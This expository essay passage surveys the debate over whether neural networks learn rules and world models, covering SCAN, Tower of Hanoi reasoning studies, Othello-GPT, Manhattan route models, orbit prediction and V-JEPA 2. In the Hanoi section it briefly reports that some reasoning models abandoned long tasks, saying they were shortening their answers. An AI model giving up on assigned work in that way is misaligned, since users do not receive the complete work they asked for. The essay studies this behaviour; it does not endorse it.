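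In June 2022, LeCun and Browning claimed in a Noema essay that everyone in deep learning agrees on the need to manipulate symbols. In his reply, also in Noema, Marcus called this a walk-back of decades of history. Christopher Manning, a Stanford researcher on language and neural networks with no obvious stake in the quarrel, asked whether the claim had been true ten years earlier, or even in 2022. So Marcus was right that the claim about "everyone" was false. But he overstated his case against Hinton by quoting a 2020 remark that deep learning would "be able to do everything" without Hinton's qualification that this would take "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs".

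The two sides were fairly close once they stopped arguing about who had said what. Marcus agreed that a machine might learn to manipulate symbols, but said that such a machine would still be a hybrid. He thought it more likely that something has to be built in, partly because of an experiment his laboratory had published in 1999. Seven-month-old babies listened for two minutes to made-up sentences with one pattern, such as "ga ti ga". They then heard sentences made of new syllables, and attended longer to those with a different pattern, such as "wo fe fe". Marcus concluded that they had learned a rule about variables (the first item equals the third) and not a list of sounds. Some connectionists answered that a network could do the same if it had first practiced telling whether two syllables match. Seven months of listening might give a baby such practice, so the results don't show whether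 the ability is innate.

Marcus also noted that LeCun chose the six modules in his 2022 design himself, including a hard-wired one that measures the agent's discomfort. He asked why LeCun would build in discomfort but refuse to build in symbols. LeCun would presumably answer with his usual objection about gradients, to which Marcus replied that symbols do not in themselves rule out differentiation.

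### Hybrid research under deep learning

Many hybrids date from the years when the leaders of deep learning were most powerful, which suggests that those leaders did not suppress them. In December 2015, NIPS, the main conference on neural networks, hosted a workshop on integrating neural and symbolic approaches. The invited speakers included Marcus, Smolensky and Witbrock, as well as researchers from DeepMind and from Facebook AI Research, the laboratory that LeCun directed. The NeSy workshops continued throughout this period and became a full conference in 2024.

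Hybrid research also received funding, though much less than LLMs did. In 2017 IBM pledged $240 million over ten years to a joint laboratory with MIT. The pledge covered all kinds of AI, but members of the laboratory helped to create the concept learner. In 2022 DARPA launched a programme called Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning. Marcus's companies attracted money too. Uber bought Geometric Intelligence in 2016, and Robust.AI, which he had founded with Brooks and others, raised $15 million in 2020.

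The better-supported complaint is that hybrids received a disproportionately small share of funding. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Hao writes that funding went "almost exclusively" to the purely connectionist side. Marcus told Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, that venture capitalists wanted to invest only in LLMs and that there was "no oxygen left for anything else". A young researcher choosing a subject in 2020 would have noticed the difference in salaries and computing resources, and probably the mockery too, but nobody has measured how many researchers this put off. Investors also had a reason to prefer neural networks that was unrelated to Hinton's jokes. Networks kept improving as companies spent more on them, and no hybrid for general use had shown similar gains.

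To support his stronger claim, that useful ideas came years late because of Hinton, Marcus needs an example of a hybrid that researchers could have built earlier if Hinton's views had not stood in the way. Marcus cites as successes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, which solve mathematical problems. AlphaFold is a doubtful case, since it relies almost entirely on a neural network. All three came from DeepMind, which Google has owned since 2014, and Hinton worked for Google from 2013 to 2023.

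## Can a network learn a rule it was never given?

The quarrel about Hinton's influence rested on a claim that experiments can test. Marcus, like Fodor and Pylyshyn before him, argued that a network trained only on examples does not reliably learn the rule behind them, so it fails on cases that differ enough from its training examples. Since 1986 researchers have tested this claim in experiments with English verbs, babies, made-up commands and puzzles.

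### The past tense

Most English verbs follow a rule of adding "-ed" in the past tense, and people extend this rule to words they have never heard. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a picture of a man who "knows how to rick" and asked what he did yesterday. Most answered "ricked". But about 180 verbs, including many of the most common, are irregular. Young children often say "went" at first, then sometimes say "goed", and eventually settle on "went". Many psychologists saw "goed" as a sign that the child had discovered the rule and was overusing it.

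In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland built a network that went through a similar stage without being given a rule. It took the sound of a verb as input and produced the sound of its past tense. It had 460 input units, 460 output units and a single layer of weights between them, which they trained with Rosenblatt's method for the perceptron. They began with ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. Once the network had learned most of these, they added 410 more verbs, most of them regular. The network then started adding "-ed" to irregular verbs it had previously got right, and later recovered. On 72 regular verbs that were not in its training set, it got 92% of the sound features right.

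The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied in 1988 with a critique of more than 100 pages. They counted whole words instead of sound features and found that the network got about a third of the new regular verbs wrong. For "mail" it produced "membled". They attributed the childlike dip to the training schedule, because the share of regular verbs had jumped from 2 in 10 to 336 in 420 just as the errors began, and no child's vocabulary changes that suddenly. The network also identified verbs only by their sound, so it had to give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense, although a bell "rang", a cook "wrung" out a cloth and soldiers "ringed" a city. Because of the way it coded sounds, it could have learned just as easily to say every verb backwards, which no language does.

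Pinker's own theory was a hybrid in which people store irregular verbs in an associative memory, which works much like a network, and apply the rule to everything else. Marcus, then Pinker's student, supported this in 1992 with a count of 11,521 irregular past tenses in the recorded speech of 83 children. The typical child made errors like "goed" in only about 2.5% of them. On Pinker's theory, a child who says "goed" has failed to recall "went" and fallen back on the rule.

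Errors like "membled" were a weakness of that network, not of networks in general. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a modern recurrent network, which reads and writes a word one sound at a time, on about 4,000 English verbs. It got about 99% of unfamiliar regular verbs right. The next year Maria Corkery and colleagues retrained the same kind of network from many random starting weights and tested it on nonsense verbs that people had also been asked about. The networks' agreement with people varied with the starting weights, and even their pooled answers matched people's less well than those of an older rule-based model did.

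A network can learn to produce regular past tenses, though it may not do this the way a child does. But the test is rather easy, because nearly every new English verb sounds like some verb in the training set, so a network can do well by resemblance alone.

### Seven-month-old babies

In Marcus's 1999 infant study, the test sentences shared only a pattern with the ones the babies had just heard. Each of its three experiments had 16 babies. A light flashed beside whichever loudspeaker was playing, and the experimenters timed how long the baby looked towards it. In the first experiment, the babies looked for an average of 9.0 seconds when the new sentences broke the pattern and 6.3 seconds when they followed it, and 15 of the 16 looked longer when the pattern was broken.

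Marcus and his colleagues used the other two experiments to rule out simpler explanations. In the second, they chose syllables so that the babies could not rely on a sequence of sound features, such as voiced and unvoiced consonants. The babies might also have been noticing only that "ga ti ti" contains an immediate repeat and "ga ti ga" does not, so in the third experiment they compared "ga ti ti" with "ga ga ti", which both contain one. The babies still told the patterns apart.

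A simple network that has one input unit per syllable and learns to predict the next syllable cannot do this. Training on "ga" and "ti" never adjusts the weights that lead from "wo", just as training on even numbers teaches the last output unit only to produce 0. Some connectionists responded by changing the network. Gerry Altmann and Zoltán Dienes kept its core weights fixed during the test and let only the weights from the new syllables adapt. The network could then distinguish the patterns. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman first trained their network to match syllables. Marcus objected that the training signal came from outside the network, so something else had already worked out which syllables were the same.

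Later evidence favours Marcus on one narrow point. In 2008 Judit Gervain and colleagues measured blood flow in the brains of newborns two or three days old. They found stronger responses to sequences like "mubaba", which ends in a repeat, than to sequences with no repeat. The newborns had had little time to learn this, although babies hear some speech in the womb. They did not, however, distinguish the "ga ti ga" type of pattern from sequences without repeats. Babies may well be born able to detect neighbouring repeats, but Marcus had in mind much more general machinery for handling variables. In 2019 Hugh Rabagliati and colleagues pooled the results of 20 papers and found that older babies do learn such patterns, but that the average effect is small, and smaller than the first study suggested.

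### Jump around left twice

By 2017 recurrent networks were the best translators of ordinary language, and almost every sentence they translated was new to them. That made it much harder to argue that networks cannot generalise. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, separated new sentences that resemble the training examples from new sentences that only a rule connects to them. Their test, SCAN, contains 20,910 commands made from 13 words. Each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions, built from six possible actions. One example is "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice":

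1. "Jump around left" means turn left and jump, four times over, which is 8 actions.
2. "Twice" repeats all of that, making 16.
3. "Walk opposite right" means turn right, turn right again and walk, which is 3 actions.
4. "Thrice" makes that 9.
5. "And" puts the first part before the second, for 25 actions in all. ("After" would reverse the order.)

A person who understands each word can work out any command in SCAN. Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of recurrent networks and tested them in several ways.

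When Lake and Baroni held back a random fifth of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of them right. Their most reliable design got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands. They stressed that this was a real achievement, since the whole commands were new. But the parts were very familiar, and "jump opposite right", for instance, appeared in many other training commands.

Next they trained the networks only on commands that take up to 22 actions and tested them on longer ones, such as the example above. The best network got 20.8% right. Some of the failures came from stopping too early, so they forced the networks to produce the right number of actions. This raised the best score to 60.2%, but accuracy still fell as the sequences grew.

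The third test came closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Training included "jump" only by itself, along with every combination of "walk", "run" and "look". The networks then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice", and the best one got 1.2% right. The same test with "turn left" gave 90.3%, because the action of turning left also occurred in many other training commands, such as "walk left", while the action of jumping occurred only with the bare word "jump".

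English speakers know that "jump" and "walk" are both verbs, but the network was never given that information, so it may have no reason to treat them alike. Lake and Baroni raised this objection themselves and added some combined "jump" commands to the training. With 8 of them the network got 38.3% of the remaining commands right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. A learner that had found the rule for "twice" would hardly need 32 examples. Even the successful networks made strange errors, such as one that correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but could not carry out "jump right and turn left".

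Other researchers found problems with the benchmark as well as with the networks. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that overly simple models can do well on SCAN without any compositional skill, and proposes a harder version. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up in which convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones on SCAN, but their errors did not correspond to any particular rule. This result is hard for both sides to explain, because a system that had learned some of the rules and missed others should fail on every command that needs a missing rule.

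### Practice on many small languages

Lake and Baroni had suggested that a network might learn to look for rules if its training included many environments, each with its own rules of a similar kind. Six years later, they tested this idea in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They used a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs. It had about 1.4 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

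The researchers first tested people on an invented language in which the answers were rows of coloured circles. Some words name a colour: "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. Others determine how the circles are arranged. "Wif blicket dax" puts the red circle between two green ones, and "kiki" swaps the sequences on either side of it. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" is therefore blue, green, red, green. After 14 examples, 25 people answered ten new questions and gave exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time.

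The network trained on 100,000 small languages of this sort, each with its own randomly generated rules, a few examples and some questions. "Dax" might mean red in one language and be an instruction to repeat something in the next, so instead of memorising meanings, the network had to learn to work them out from the examples and combine them. Lake and Baroni then fixed the weights and tested the network on the language they had used with people, which it had not seen. It gave the right sequence 82.4% of the time. On answers longer than any in the examples, it scored 77.8% and people scored 72.5%.

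It also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people, such as treating every word as the name of a colour, but Lake and Baroni had mixed such mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people make them.

The same approach solved the "jump" test on SCAN but not the one with longer sequences:

| SCAN test | Best recurrent network (2017) | Standard transformer (2023) | Transformer with practice on changing meanings (2023) |
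|---|---|---|---|
| Random commands held back | 99.8% | 100% | 99.98% |
| "Jump" seen only by itself | 1.2% | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| Longer action sequences | 20.8% | not given | 0% |

This is the best answer so far to the claim that a standard network cannot be systematic. The transformer's design was the same with and without the practice, so the improvement must come from the training. But Lake and Baroni write that the network does not automatically handle kinds of generalisation it has not practised. In SCAN, it had practised new words but not longer sequences. This fits Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection that a network's systematicity depends on its designer's choices.

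An advocate of hybrids could add that the practice languages came from a program that people wrote. It generated rules, applied them exactly and gave the network the results, an arrangement that is the fourth of Kautz's types. Lake and Baroni are right to call the finished network an ordinary neural network, since it contains no such program. Still, someone had to know what a rule-governed language looks like before the network could learn to expect one. Children might get comparable practice from years of conversation and schooling, but Lake and Baroni concede that their procedure isn't a realistic account of how children learn.

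### The Tower of Hanoi

LLMs made SCAN look like a small test. By 2025 the leading ones were "reasoning models", trained to write out long chains of working before they answer, and researchers wanted to know how far that reasoning would extend. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, using puzzles that can be made as large as needed.

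The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks stands on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to move the whole stack to the third peg. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. The solution is a short rule that refers to itself. To move n disks, move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest to its destination, then move the n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

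M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and twelve take 4,095. The rule itself never changes.

Shojaee and colleagues gave each model 25 attempts at every puzzle size, without letting it run code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero, and this happened to every model they tested. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no difference. The models also wrote less reasoning on the largest puzzles, although they were well below their output limit.

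The position of the first error is more informative than the scores. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake, but with twelve its first mistake came before move 50. The shortest twelve-disk solution begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the ten-disk puzzle, because both start by moving the top ten disks to the third peg. A program that followed the rule would make the same first 1,023 moves in both puzzles.

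Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He credits Claude Opus with most of the text. He made three main objections.

One was about River Crossing, another of the four puzzles, in which actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat without leaving any actor with a rival's agent. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but Apple had counted the models as failing it. This was plainly a mistake, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from a revised version. They pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

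Another objection concerned the length of the answers. At about 10 tokens (words or parts of words) per move, a solution takes about 2,550 tokens for eight disks and 41,000 for twelve, and would exceed the 64,000-token limit at thirteen. Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit but argued that the models were deliberately stopping early, since some had written that they were shortening the list to save space. Shojaee and colleagues answered that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, so the models were making errors and not just leaving answers unfinished.

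Lawsen's last objection was that a list of moves is a poor test of whether a model has learned the solution. He asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials for precise figures, but nobody disputes that models can write such a program. Shojaee and colleagues replied that this is weak evidence, because such programs are all over the internet and the models had surely seen them. They compared it to letting a student use software in an exam on integration.

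The engineer Sean Goedecke drew a different conclusion from the same fact. He argued that if the models had already learned the method from their training text, it is no surprise that putting it in the prompt did not help. That seems right, and it changes what the experiment measures. The models had the rule in the sense that they could state and program it, but they could not carry it out by hand for hundreds of steps.

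### Giving up or getting it wrong

Two later studies help settle the argument about output length. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) gave six models Hanoi puzzles of up to twelve disks and separated failures where the model abandoned the task, saying it was too long, from those where it tried and made errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet abandoned the task in 73% of its failures, and DeepSeek R1 in 66%. The Apple study relied most on these two models, so Lawsen had a better case than the error at move 40 suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned the task in only 11% of its failures, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 5%. In the rest, they tried and made errors.

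Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the length problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. On River Crossing, once they left out the impossible cases, it solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs. It did worst on puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work, so size alone is a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model.

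Marcus conceded in *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that many people also fail with eight disks. He answered that people invented computers to be more reliable than people. That is a good argument for giving an AI system a calculator, but the human failures make the Apple result weaker evidence that LLMs lack something human minds have.

In 2026 Marcus declared the Apple paper vindicated by the robot experiment of Duggan and colleagues, in which the block task was a version of the Tower of Hanoi. But the networks that controlled the robot arm struggled with three or four blocks, a size that the LLMs in the Apple paper handled easily, and they also had to see and grip the blocks. Their failure therefore doesn't confirm that LLMs, a different kind of system, collapse at eight disks. Marcus does acknowledge that the hybrid in that experiment was built for the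 task, and that a general system would have to work out for itself what each task needs.

### Where the errors fall

If a model fails because small random errors add up, a program outside the model can fix this by keeping track of the position, asking for one move at a time, and taking the majority answer from several attempts at each move. In 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used this method to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

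Voting works less well on Checkers Jumping, where two rows of n pieces swap places along a line in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave the models the full strategy and asked for single moves. On Hanoi with up to twelve disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step. On Checkers Jumping, it was almost never wrong at most steps but wrong more than half the time at a few. Voting can't help at those few steps, because the majority is wrong. The difficult positions were also largely different for each model, so they do not seem to be inherently difficult.

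To address this, Pushkin and Abbé had the model predict eight moves ahead when its answers disagreed, which can reveal that a move leads nowhere. GPT-5.2 then solved the version with 17 pieces on each side, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs. However, the method depends on an ordinary program that stores the position, compares the answers and triggers the longer predictions.

These errors resemble the one on SCAN, where a network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". People who are bored or tired make mistakes in unpredictable places, while people who have misunderstood a rule make the same mistake wherever it applies. The models' errors fit neither pattern, which suggests that they have learned a very good approximation to the rule that fails in a few cases.

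### Newer models without tools

All the models in the Apple study are now old. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro succeed at block-stacking problems, which closely resemble another puzzle on which the older models' accuracy had collapsed. No one appears to have tested the models released in the second half of 2026 on Hanoi without tools, but two other tests come close.

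In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) designed a problem that no model can have memorised. Each instance has a hidden list of clauses. A clause names three of twelve switches and is true when all three are on. Each row of data gives the switch settings, the clauses that count in that row, and a final digit, which is 1 if an odd number of those clauses are true and 0 otherwise. The model receives the clauses found so far and 32 rows, and has to find the next clause. It can do this by working out what the known clauses contribute to each row's final digit, cancelling that, and looking for the three switches that explain what remains. The method is the same however long the list is, but with 255 known clauses, about half of which count in any row, it takes some 4,000 separate checks.

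| Known clauses | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right. Four more of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts with code ended in server errors. Koplow and colleagues checked whether the benefit came from writing the program or from running it. After a smaller model had solved a problem by running code, they left the working program in view, removed the model's ability to run it and asked for the next clause. The model's accuracy was 0.4%, no better than guessing.

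This is strong evidence that, well into 2026, models could have a rule and still fail to carry it out, but it is much weaker evidence about their reasoning in general. Koplow and colleagues themselves cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, released in September 2026, as a sign that such models can reason beyond their training data. Likewise, a mathematician who can prove a new theorem may still make mistakes when doing 4,000 tedious checks without a computer.

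*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tests agents on visual puzzles in two settings, one where they act directly on the screen and one where they can run code. In Nut and Bolt, a puzzle about sorting pieces into stacks, GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, started from the same position as a human player and finished in 65 changes. The human needed 431 and restarted 17 times. Running code did not help Astra, which took 67 changes in that setting. However, the screen shows the position after every move, so the model never has to keep track of hundreds of moves in its own text, as the models in the Hanoi tests did.

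Astra did worse at Bolt Unscrew, where the player takes boards apart and has to keep some holes free for the bolts. No agent cleared more than four of the eight hard levels, while the human cleared all eight. On one level Astra, running code, repeated the same hopeless opening in its first five attempts and succeeded on the eighth. The human changed the opening after failing and cleared the level on the third attempt.

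## Do networks trained to predict form world models?

A network that makes mistakes when it applies a rule hundreds of times may still keep track of the situation it is in. Many connectionists expect this of any network that predicts well. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network must follow the plot of a detective novel to predict the murderer's name when the detective is about to reveal it on the last page. If he is right, training a network to predict gives it a latent world model, so nobody needs to write an explicit one. Sceptics answer that a network can predict well from a long list of surface patterns, such as which words tend to follow which, without modelling whatever produced the text.

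Novels are a poor test of whether networks form world models, because nobody can write down the true state of the story's world at each point. Researchers have therefore trained networks on small worlds whose state a program can compute.

### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour.

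The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves, such as E3 or C5, and learned to predict a legal next move. The moves were encoded as 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each square except the four that hold discs at the start. The training data didn't state that there is a board, that C4 is next to C5 or that discs change colour. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every training game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games.

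Li and colleagues then tested whether Othello-GPT represents the board internally. After each move, every layer of the network produces a vector of 512 numbers, its activations. They trained a probe to predict from this vector whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about a quarter of squares when applied to an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, so the best probe's accuracy depended on what the network had learned in training.

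A simpler probe, which could only take weighted sums of the 512 numbers, was wrong about at least 20% of squares. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found the reason in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Weighted sums work well for detecting whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, but not whether it is black. Working out whether it is black requires combining "mine or theirs" with "whose turn is it", which is a version of the exclusive or that the perceptron could not compute.

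Even an accurate probe leaves a doubt, because activations can contain information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues tested this by editing the activations:

1. They gave Othello-GPT the moves of an unfinished game and picked a square, such as E6, that held a white disc.
2. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read E6 as black. This was gradient descent again, but it changed the activations and left all the weights alone.
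3. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because those layers otherwise partly restored the true board from the earlier moves.
4. They let the network finish and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board.

Across 1,000 edited positions, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. A network that ignored the edits would have averaged 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the network averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 if it had ignored the edits.

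The edit is stronger evidence than the probe because it changed only the internal board, not the list of moves, and the predicted moves changed to fit. The network must therefore be using that board to choose its moves. The unreachable boards also rule out a lookup table of familiar positions. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on Othello and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy.

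### Taxi directions in Manhattan

A high rate of legal moves does not by itself show that a network has a model of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

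Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on routes, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. Some transformers trained on the shortest routes between two points and others on random walks through the streets. On journeys not in the training data, 97% of the routes the shortest-route model produced were the shortest possible.

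Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models had a consistent map. In the five-cell corridor, an agent that starts in cell 2 can reach cell 1 by going left, or by going right, left and left. Its next options are the same either way, so a model that tracks the agent's position should allow the same continuations after both routes, and different continuations after routes that end in different places. Their last test forced the models to take detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with another legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination.

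| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Treats two routes to the same place alike | 10% | 50% |
| Finds the continuations that tell two places apart | 20% | 100% |
| Valid route, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid route, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 99% |
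| Valid route, 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
| Valid route, 75% chance | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged just under 40 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of journeys that long would include at least one detour, and the model failed on about a third of its journeys. A single detour therefore seems to have been enough to make the model fail.

The random-walk model handled detours well, but when Vafa and colleagues drew the streets that its routes implied, some ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Occasional errors alone did not explain this, because when they added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

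The training data made a large difference in the study, which people often cite as proof that good predictors lack world models. A car on a shortest route is never in the wrong street, so the first model had no examples of recovering from a mistake. Model size doesn't explain the gap, because a third model, as large as the random-walk one but trained on nearly shortest routes, completed only 3% of journeys with a 10% chance of detours. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. The network that Li and colleagues had trained on random games treated two move sequences leading to the same board alike 98% of the time, and it kept playing legally after detours. A version trained on about 110,000 championship games scored 0% on the same test, and only 5% of its games were fully legal with a 10% chance of detours.

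### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position because he knew that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton explained the ellipse with a force that also accounts for falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns anything like Newton's law.

They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.) They then trained it a little further on a new task, which was to give the force on a planet, and studied how it extended what it had learned to new cases. Newton's law makes the force depend on the two masses and the distance between them:

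F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

A program searched for the formula that best described the network's answers and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

A smaller version of the test used the LLMs o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the results were poor, although all three models could have stated Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems and used models that are now old.

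The orbit network had never trained on forces, and someone who knew only Kepler's ellipses would fail too. The researchers also ran a test that involved no forces, in a world that is nearly the corridor without its key and door. They trained a network on lists of moves (left, right or stay) along a line of five cells, and it learned to predict legal moves perfectly. They then gave each cell a random label, 0 or 1, showed the network 100 labelled examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to every list of moves that ended in the same cell. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.48, and an older type of recurrent network scored 0.78. Even with only five states, the transformer did not reliably learn new facts in terms of where the agent was.

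In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed the missing force law to the experimental setup. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training the network treated neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. The trained network had only partly learned which bins were close together. Liu's team entered the coordinates as numbers and added noise to them during training so that the network learned to correct small errors. They also varied how many past positions the network could use.

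The number of past positions the network saw had the most effect on what probes could recover. In the simulation, a planet at distance 1 from the sun moves in a circle, and the network sees it every 0.2 units of time. If its last two positions were (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0), moving in a straight line would take it next to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull shifts it by 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network that sees only two positions therefore needs something like the force to predict well, and probes recovered the force from its activations with an R² of about 0.999. A network that saw 100 positions could fit an ellipse instead. Probes recovered the shape of the ellipse from it with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9.

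This is a good reply to the claim that transformers cannot represent such a law, but it also weakens Sutskever's argument. The network that used ellipses predicted better than the one that used forces, so training that rewards only prediction would favor the ellipses. Liu's team got a network to use Newton's forces by limiting it to two positions, a limit they chose because they knew the form of Newton's law. Their simulation also gave every sun the same mass, and they tested for the force with probes, whereas Vafa's team had used a new task.

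### Language models and changing situations

Probing requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can't probe the strongest models of 2026, whose weights are private, and have studied smaller or older models with public weights instead. In one common task, a text lists which objects are in which boxes, describes some moves and asks what one box now contains. A model could keep a running record of every box, as SHRDLU's database did, or it could collect the relevant moves only when asked. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied open models with up to 70 billion weights and described their tracking as "non-incremental", which fits the second method.

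A model that works this way can still answer well. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that even models with fewer than a billion weights keep track of things in natural stories better than people do. But such a model has to work out the situation again for each question, so its answers may be inconsistent. Vafa's 2024 study found this inconsistency in GPT-4, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But in 79% of cases where two different sets of clues left the same seatings open, its judgment of at least one further clue depended on which set it had been given.

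Two studies tested models as simulators. *From Word to World* (2025) trained LLMs to predict the next state of text environments and found that they kept the state coherent over long interactions if the training covered enough kinds of behaviour. *World Agent* (2026) asked eight models to keep a simulated world running by turning a story's events into changes in an explicit record. Their scores fell steadily as the experimenters removed ready-made structure from the world, and all eight were worst at checking causes.

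### V-JEPA 2 and its successors

Game moves and words are already symbols, whereas LeCun's claim is about learning from sensory input. In a 2025 talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that AI needs systems that learn world models from such input, including intuitive physics from video.

Quentin Garrido and colleagues tested this with a method from research on babies. They showed networks possible and impossible events, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen, and measured how far each video departed from the network's prediction. According to their abstract, JEPA-style networks were sensitive to the permanence and shape of objects, even when trained on only one week of video. Networks that predicted pixels performed close to chance, as did LLMs that can process images. The result is evidence against the view that such knowledge has to be innate. But prediction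 alone was not enough, since the benefit depended on what the network had to predict.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) reports the main test of whether this knowledge helps a robot. The team trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then froze it and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video with recorded actions. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, planned the movements of robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. It picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere in 65% to 80% of attempts. But the experimenters had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps, so the model did not have to work out their order.

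Tasks whose steps must be done in a particular order are much harder. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2-AC on six tasks with a real robot, after further training on 180 demonstrations. The model succeeded in 24 of 120 attempts. In one task, the robot had to move a cup that was blocking a drawer before it could open the drawer. Moving the cup brings the scene no closer to a picture of the open drawer, so the planner is unlikely to choose that step, just as it is unlikely to fetch the key in the corridor. A new method that learned from practice which intermediate goals the robot could reach raised the total to 64 of 120. It started with the same world model, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in the planning.

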